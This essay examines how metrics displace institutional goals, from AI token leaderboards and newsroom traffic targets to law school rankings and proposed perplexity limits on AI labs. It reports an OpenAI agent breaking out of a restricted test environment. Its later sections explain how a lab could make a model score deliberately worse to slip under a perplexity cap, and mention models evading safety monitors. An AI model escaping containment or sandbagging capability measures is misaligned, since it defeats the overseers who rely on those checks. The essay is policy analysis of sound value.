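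Salesforce shows how a token target can keep rising. Engineers there could look up any colleague's spending, and the company expected at least $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, a rival tool. Many engineers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. If everyone aims 5 percent above last month's average, spending rises by 80 percent in a year, even if nobody has more work to do. Gawker's traffic targets also rose with past results, but readers' interest limited how much traffic writers could attract.

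### The case for a push

Managers can reasonably argue that people seldom change how they work without an incentive. Even Luria, who thought Amazon's tokenmaxxing unhealthy, said most people won't try something new without one. Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct", though he thought companies should rank engineers by output (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*).

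Shopify, which makes software for online stores, has the record that best supports the defense. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, the first Gergely knew of, when AI coding tools were weaker and many programmers had barely tried them. The head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with their tokens, so anyone who had wasted them would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off people whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the increase was intentional. Thawar also learned to look at who was using the most expensive tokens, because those people were often doing interesting, in-depth work.

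This supports the view that institutions decide what a metric means. Shopify and Meta ranked people by the same number, but at Shopify a manager with authority regularly asked what the number stood for. Most of the evidence comes from Thawar, who ran the system and had reason to speak well of it. Shopify still had problems despite managing the dashboard well. In September its chief executive complained of "slop grenades," AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

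The defense also justifies only a temporary target, because a person who needs a push to try AI has had it after a few weeks. Amazon's goal of having more than 80 percent of its developers use AI every week suits this purpose fairly well. A developer meets the goal by using AI once a week and gains nothing by using it more, whereas a ranking by tokens keeps rewarding additional use.

Amazon's October memo keeps some pressure on engineers to use AI. Terkowitz calls the usage metrics "deeply flawed" but considers them appropriate to use with care. He advises managers to find out why users at the 10th percentile use AI so little, and whether the output of those at the 90th has grown to match their use. He also writes that when an engineer's work doesn't benefit from AI, that is "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). This is a sensible way to treat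 low usage, but one engineer in ten will always be in the lowest tenth, however much everyone uses AI. Those who cheated on Kirorank had also already disbelieved one assurance about how managers would use the figures.

### Did more use lead to better work?

Amazon's main evidence for keeping the metrics is that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter." Terkowitz writes that the teams that took up AI most have become more productive, while the others are falling behind. This may well be true, but stronger teams may adopt new tools sooner, and AI raises some measures of output almost automatically. An agent that splits one change into five uses more tokens and produces more code changes, and the memo itself lists code changes among the flawed metrics.

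Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive." He recommended more of this spending, with no limit. One excellent engineer's results are poor evidence about the other 85,000 people on the leaderboard, some of whom were using tokens only to raise their counts.

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, was more doubtful in May. He said "that link is not there yet" about the connection between heavier AI use and more useful features for customers, though he allowed that Uber might be releasing more. His remark is more credible than most because Uber had encouraged the heavy use and he had little to gain by admitting his doubts. It also reflects how hard the effect is to measure, so it doesn't show that there was no effect.

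Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees in 2026. Rogelberg reports that 42 percent said regular AI use saved them about a workday a week. Yet half said they weren't spending the saved time on other strategic work, and 66 percent had received little or no guidance on how to spend it. If those answers are accurate, AI can save a great deal of time without much benefit to the employer, and a token count would reflect only the time saved, not whether the employer benefited.

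None of this evidence isolates the effect of a leaderboard. A company could measure that effect by introducing a leaderboard to some teams a few months before others and comparing their finished work. Amazon could also compare token use and output before and after Kirorank closed. If token use fell sharply in the weeks after the closure while engineers delivered as much useful code as before, the drop would be a fair estimate of the tokens wasted.

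### Gaming rather than changed goals

Employees have mostly described gaming the metric. They raised the count with work they knew was worthless, so they were still judging the work by another standard. The Microsoft engineer who watched the agent fail knew how to do the job faster. Some real work did suffer, as it does when people respond to incentives. Asking an agent for an answer that is already in the documentation wastes an engineer's time as well as tokens, and at Meta the rush to produce code may have caused outages.

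Huang's remark comes closer to application capture, because he proposed to judge an engineer by consumption. But he sells the chips, and the figure may have been a sales pitch. A long-serving Meta engineer gave Gergely a different explanation for the leaderboard there, suspecting that the company had wanted more AI use all along because records of programmers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, the number matched a real but unstated goal, though records of people giving agents pointless tasks would be poor training material.

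The companies' retreat also counts against a deep change of goals. Executives objected to the bills within months. If they had come to value AI use for its own sake, they would have found the money or at least regretted the caps. However, an institution can drop a metric because it costs too much without having thought about what it wanted from the metric.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a hospital, school, public agency or newsroom changed its aims after it began measuring AI use. The evidence comes almost entirely from technology companies, and much of it is what a few employees told reporters. Other institutions may behave differently, though not necessarily better. A school that pays a fixed price for its AI licenses could reward heavy use by teachers for years without getting the kind of bill that alarmed Uber.

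### When AI inflates the count of papers

Universities have long used the count of a researcher's papers, another number that AI now makes easy to raise. The effect is clear at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field. The previous two editions each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

Many of the new papers may be good. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, are becoming more frequent. The program committee worries in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A correct proof adds to knowledge even if AI found it. But hiring committees also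 used papers to judge what their authors could do, and papers can mislead them about that even if every theorem is true.

The committee therefore adopted experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so authors must answer publicly for what they submit. The committee gave up the double-blind review used for STOC 2026, which hid authors' names from reviewers so that a famous name couldn't help a weak paper.

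The cap stops one person from submitting a large number of papers, but it does little to limit the total when many people each submit one or two more. Submissions doubled with the cap in place, though they might have risen further without it.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a mathematical model of what such growth could do. Reviewers check a share q of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by a proxy, such as how polished they look. The proxy equals a paper's true value plus a random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value, the correlation between scores and true value is

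1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Suppose reviewers have time to check 800 papers, and r is 1. With 800 submissions, q is 1 and the correlation is perfect. With 1,665 submissions, q falls to 0.48 but the correlation only falls to 0.89, a drop few people would notice.

Authors' incentives can change much more. In the model, an author divides a unit of effort between sound work, e, and appearance, 1 − e, and chooses e to maximize

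f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

Here f is the author's gain from sound work, and γ is how much the author gains from polishing when nobody checks. Suppose f(e) = e − e²/2, so each extra bit of sound work adds a little less than the last, and γ = 1. At 800 submissions, the author puts 100 percent of their effort into sound work, and that share falls to 48 percent at 1,665. If AI then makes polishing twice as effective, the author's best choice is to put no effort into sound work, though scores still track quality at 0.89.

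These numbers are invented, and You and colleagues have no data showing that researchers behave this way. The example also assumes that reviewers' capacity stays fixed, but STOC lets them use AI, and software can check some proofs outright. Checking could even become easier in mathematics. Judging whether a result matters, or whether its author understands it, is harder to automate.

A separate proposal would change the reward for publishing. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Older candidates could present everything they wrote before that date, while someone who started a doctorate in 2026 could present only three works.

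Limiting candidates to three papers reduces the advantage of writing many but doesn't remove it, for the same reason that a lab benefits from testing 27 models and publishing the best score. If the quality of a candidate's papers varies randomly along a bell curve, the best three of 10 will average about 1.1 standard deviations above that candidate's norm, and the best three of 30 about 1.7. A candidate who produced 30 with AI would still have to explain the chosen three to the committee, which is difficult for someone who did little of the thinking.

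## Can an institution take its goals back from a metric?

Hiring committees that stop counting papers are trying to undo a habit that took decades to form. Removing the reward should be enough if the metric changed only people's incentives, but not if it changed their idea of good work. Few institutions have simply removed a metric and observed the effect. Most have added a rival measure, withdrawn from a ranking or found other funding, so their results need some interpretation.

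### Gawker's bonus for talking to readers

Nick Denton wanted more from Gawker's writers than traffic. He believed the best stories came from a writer working with devoted readers, who could send tips, act as sources and argue over a piece. Gawker built a publishing platform, Kinja, where readers could comment on posts and publish their own. The plan required writers to spend time in the comments, but Petre found that management struggled to get them to do it.

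Joel Johnson, then the editorial director, told writers to join the comments on at least 80 percent of their posts, and named those who missed the target. Some writers told Petre that they could easily meet it by replying "great point!" or something similarly empty, because nobody measured the quality of replies. A real conversation took time away from posting, and fewer posts could mean fewer unique visitors.

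Executives then created a Kinja bonus, modeled on the one for traffic. A site might receive 1 or 2 percent of its monthly budget for good participation in conversations with readers, or nothing, and nobody could calculate the amount in advance. The traffic bonus had a known formula and could reach 20 percent. Even if the Kinja bonus had been perfectly fair, a site lead who needed money for the staff would have told them to keep posting, because traffic paid more.

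The staff mainly complained that they couldn't check the bonus. One site lead found it odd that a "metrics-driven company" was rewarding something for which it had "no numerical proof." Denton's managers had spent years teaching writers to judge their performance by numbers, and an executive's opinion now looked arbitrary to them. Traffic had apparently changed what people at Gawker would accept as a fair judgment of their work, as well as what they were paid for.

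Still, the episode is little evidence of what would have happened without traffic targets, because Gawker kept them. Many writers also had a reason unrelated to metrics for avoiding the comments. Commenters insulted them daily, and women and people of color sometimes received threats. Some felt the company was making harassment part of the job. Petre expected the resistance to continue even if management made the rules clearer, and these writers might have resisted under any pay scheme.

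### Leaving the law school ranking

In November 2022, Yale Law School, which *U.S. News* had ranked first year after year, announced that it would no longer take part in the rankings. Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford followed, according to IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022), a bulletin from a legal research institute in Denver. Above the Law's *With Law Schools Dropping Like Flies From Its Ranking* (2023) reports that 12 of the top 14 schools withdrew, and about 10 percent of law schools overall. That implies that only about eight of the other 180 or so schools withdrew, or 4 percent. Leaving was easiest for famous schools, because the students they admit don't need a ranking to know their reputation. A third-tier school would have had to explain its withdrawal to applicants.

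The schools that left complained that the formula undervalued public interest jobs, gave no credit for jobs that a school paid for itself, and did not reward scholarships based on financial need. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, called the system "perverse," according to the Yale Daily News article *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*. Espeland and Sauder had heard similar complaints from deans years earlier. After three decades under the ranking, the deans of the schools that left could still list the work it discouraged, which suggests that it had not fully replaced the schools' own goals, at least at the top schools.

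Withdrawing did not remove a school from the list, however. Spivey Consulting's *Implications of Yale Law Withdrawing from the U.S. News Rankings* (2022) explains that the magazine drew most of its data from public reports and its own reputation surveys, so it could keep ranking schools that refused to help. Applicants could still look up Yale's rank, and a school that fell in the rankings after withdrawing would still have faced the old penalties.

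Some deans saw no point in withdrawing from the U.S. News rankings. The University of Chicago's law school, then ranked third, kept cooperating with U.S. News, and its dean, Thomas Miles, said the school wanted "to prevent the use of inaccurate information." Vikram Amar, the law dean at the University of Illinois, had "no plans to change the way we do things," according to 2Civility's *Top Law Schools Opt Out of U.S. News & World Report Rankings*.

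Bloomberg Government's *US News Alters Law School Rankings After Yale, Harvard Quit* (2023) reports that the magazine promised some concessions on January 2, 2023, after talking with more than 100 deans and other representatives of law schools. It would give more credit for graduates who held school-funded fellowships or went on to another degree, and less weight to the reputation survey, which had made up 40 percent of a school's score. Higher Ed Dive notes that the magazine did not give the exact new formula.

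Yale stayed out, and Gerken said that seeing how *U.S. News* made decisions had "only cemented our decision." Megan Carpenter, the dean of the University of New Hampshire's law school, called the changes "too little, too late, and too vague" in a statement quoted by 2Civility's *US News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. She also worried that the debate would shrink to "tweaking their monolithic formula."

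Carpenter had a point, because the new formula makes it harder to tell whether a school has returned to its own goals. A school that now funds more public interest fellowships may be returning to an old mission or trying to raise its ranking, and its budget would look the same either way. Need-based scholarships are a better test because *U.S. News* made no concrete promise in its letter to reward them, so a school that moved money back to poorer students would have been acting on its own values. The deans' statements don't show whether schools did this. To find out, someone would have to compare scholarship budgets before and after 2022, at schools that left and schools that stayed.

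### When subscribers pay

Publishers have gone further by moving from page views to subscriptions, which changes who pays them as well as what they measure. If, to use invented figures, advertisers paid $5 for every 1,000 views and a new subscriber paid $100 in the first year, one new subscriber would bring in as much revenue that year as 20,000 views.

| Story | Views | New subscribers | Income from advertising | Income from subscriptions |
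|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's divorce | 100,000 | 3 | $500 | $300 |
| Failures at the city's best-known hospital | 20,000 | 40 | $100 | $4,000 |
| Evictions in a poor district | 20,000 | 1 | $100 | $100 |

An editor who depends on advertising has reason to prefer the divorce story, while one who depends on subscribers has reason to investigate the hospital. Relying on subscribers is therefore an improvement for anyone who thinks a newspaper should do such investigations. But the evictions rank last or tie for last under both arrangements, because the people most affected can't afford to subscribe. A newspaper that exists to inform the whole city would still have to overrule its metric to cover the evictions.

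At *The New York Times*, subscriptions paid for ambitious reporting, and the newsroom could dismiss the "arms race" for page views. But page views had never been its main goal, so its success doesn't show that a newsroom can recover after making them one. De Correspondent's success doesn't show this either, because the Dutch site had no advertising to give up. *The Washington Post* had a large base of paying readers, but its managers still used readership data to decide what to cut, and more than 60,000 subscribers left afterward. Paying readers can punish a newspaper more directly than casual visitors can, but the owner has to care and work out what they are angry about.

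Gawker made a smaller switch in 2010, from page views to unique visitors. Four years later, its writers were still looking for whatever would draw a large audience, which is unsurprising because advertisers were still paying for audience size.

The staff who quit Deadspin in 2019 come closer to a proper test. In 2020 many of them founded Defector, a staff-owned site funded mainly by subscriptions. They had spent years under Gawker's traffic rules, and at Defector they kept mixing sports with politics and whatever else interested them. If they had come to judge stories by traffic, one would have expected narrower coverage. But these were the people who had cared enough to resign, and colleagues who had come to value traffic for its own sake had less reason to leave. Those who left could also take a loyal audience with them.

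### Owners who can say no

AI labs can't easily turn to a different public for money, because they need enormous sums for computing. Their founders have instead tried to limit what investors can demand. Anthropic's filing to go public, on October 26, 2026, describes an elaborate attempt. As Fortune described it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control.

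The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. A founder who has given away most of their stock loses less when the share price falls, so they should find it easier to hold back a popular model or accept a bad quarter.

Critics of founder control object that nobody can remove a founder who goes wrong, and the history of newsroom metrics gives them some support. Denton controlled Gawker and designed its traffic incentives himself. Jeff Bezos owned the *Post* outright and said that data showed what was valuable. But the family that controlled the *Times* used the same freedom to limit the influence of traffic. Secure control lets owners either resist a metric or impose one.

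Anthropic's arrangement in particular raises doubts. The trust's powers have no end date, but the company can amend them. The founders' control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Shareholders who can't vote can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to pay staff in stock. Revenue and user figures would therefore keep much of their influence, even over people who could never be voted out.

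Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, have different structures, but the early record doesn't yet distinguish them, because both have delayed or paused training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI that improves itself. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after one of its agents broke out of a restricted test environment in September. The company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost." A delay long enough for customers to leave would be a harder test.

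### Limiting AI by a measure of prediction

OpenAI has argued that no lab should have to make that choice alone, because a cautious one would fall behind. The law deans made the same argument about *U.S. News*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress with perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ."

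Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to everything that might come next. A researcher takes the probability it gave to the token that actually came, p, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Raising e to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

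A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's abilities rest on predicting the next token, and that labs could use this skill to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. The essay also disclosed OpenAI's own scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and the company's latest models are below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to about 45 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68.

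Labs may reach that point soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the older pace and less than eight months at the newer one.

Under a limit of this kind, a lab close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas law schools and newsrooms wanted their numbers to look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If the model gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing that letter would be infinite.

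A lab could game the score more subtly. Suppose a model scores 0.80, and the lab trains it to give odds of one in a million to symbols that make up 1 percent of the test. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the score becomes 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 13.8, or 0.93. By this measure the model is now weaker than GPT-4o, which scored about 0.90, though it has lost only the ability to use a few symbols. An inspector would probably catch this. But Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a lab changes its training methods for other reasons.

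### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and added Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity.

Prediction scores miss much of what makes models capable, because labs measure them after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and writing code. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical prediction scores of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a better prediction score of about 0.876 (lower is better), but reached only 137 on the index. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but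 allowed o3, which was more capable.

OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although the two are clearly different in use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability could still improve under a perplexity limit. Among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If that held for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

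Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the score got worse while the model did not. The remaining objection, which is the most relevant to goal displacement, is that labs unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A rule meant to make AI safer could thus move research toward a more dangerous method. Campbell's law predicts this sort of damage, which a check for falsified figures would not reveal.

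Kaplan works for a competitor, and the choice of measure affects which company reaches a limit first. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a passage carries 80 units of total surprise, a model that reads it as 100 tokens averages 0.80 units per token, and one that reads it as 125 tokens averages 0.64. Anthropic would therefore have reached an unadjusted limit sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct it, but Kaplan's main objections would still apply.

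Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines made it seem. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan wants to track how capable a finished model is, whether it can evade safety monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the labs. Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit based on perplexity alone as a start, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

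### Choosing among the remedies

Hiding a metric is the easiest remedy, but it mostly works on people who aren't accountable for it. The *Times* kept traffic figures from reporters, who found other ways to see them, while editors could look at whatever figures they wanted. Hiding a metric temporarily seems more promising. If OpenAI's testers recorded their verdict on a new model before anyone saw the results of the user trial, good results couldn't make them doubt their own judgment, though managers could still ignore the verdict.

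Replacing a metric helps when the old one was bad, and OpenAI was right to drop its two faulty coding benchmarks. But the second benchmark soon failed in much the same way as the first, and people who have learned to optimize one number can quickly learn to optimize another.

Adding measures works only if they have substantial weight. Gawker's Kinja bonus was worth about a tenth as much as the bonus for traffic and changed little. How an institution combines the measures also matters. *Die Welt* added its measures into a single score, so page impressions could make up for an article's short reading times. Kaplan's measures would avoid this if each had its own limit, because a lab whose model could evade monitors could not make up for that with a reassuring perplexity score. The drawback of adding measures is that somebody has to check each one.

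Changing who pays is the remedy with the best evidence. Experiments with writers' pay show that money changes what people produce, and the token leaderboards came down within months once employers saw the bills. Changing who pays may be enough for an institution that was only responding to incentives. But it can't restore a standard that people no longer hold, and subscribers, like advertisers, will pay for only some parts of a mission.

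For an institution whose judgment has changed, the remaining remedy is to give the power to overrule the metric to someone who still judges the work in another way and whose job doesn't depend on the figures. The editors at *The Sun* who rejected their software's recommendation about the pope were in that position, unlike OpenAI's Model Behavior team in April 2025. Such people become scarce if everyone who joined before the metric retires, so a law school or newsroom that wants to preserve this option has to keep hiring and promoting them while the metric still looks harmless.
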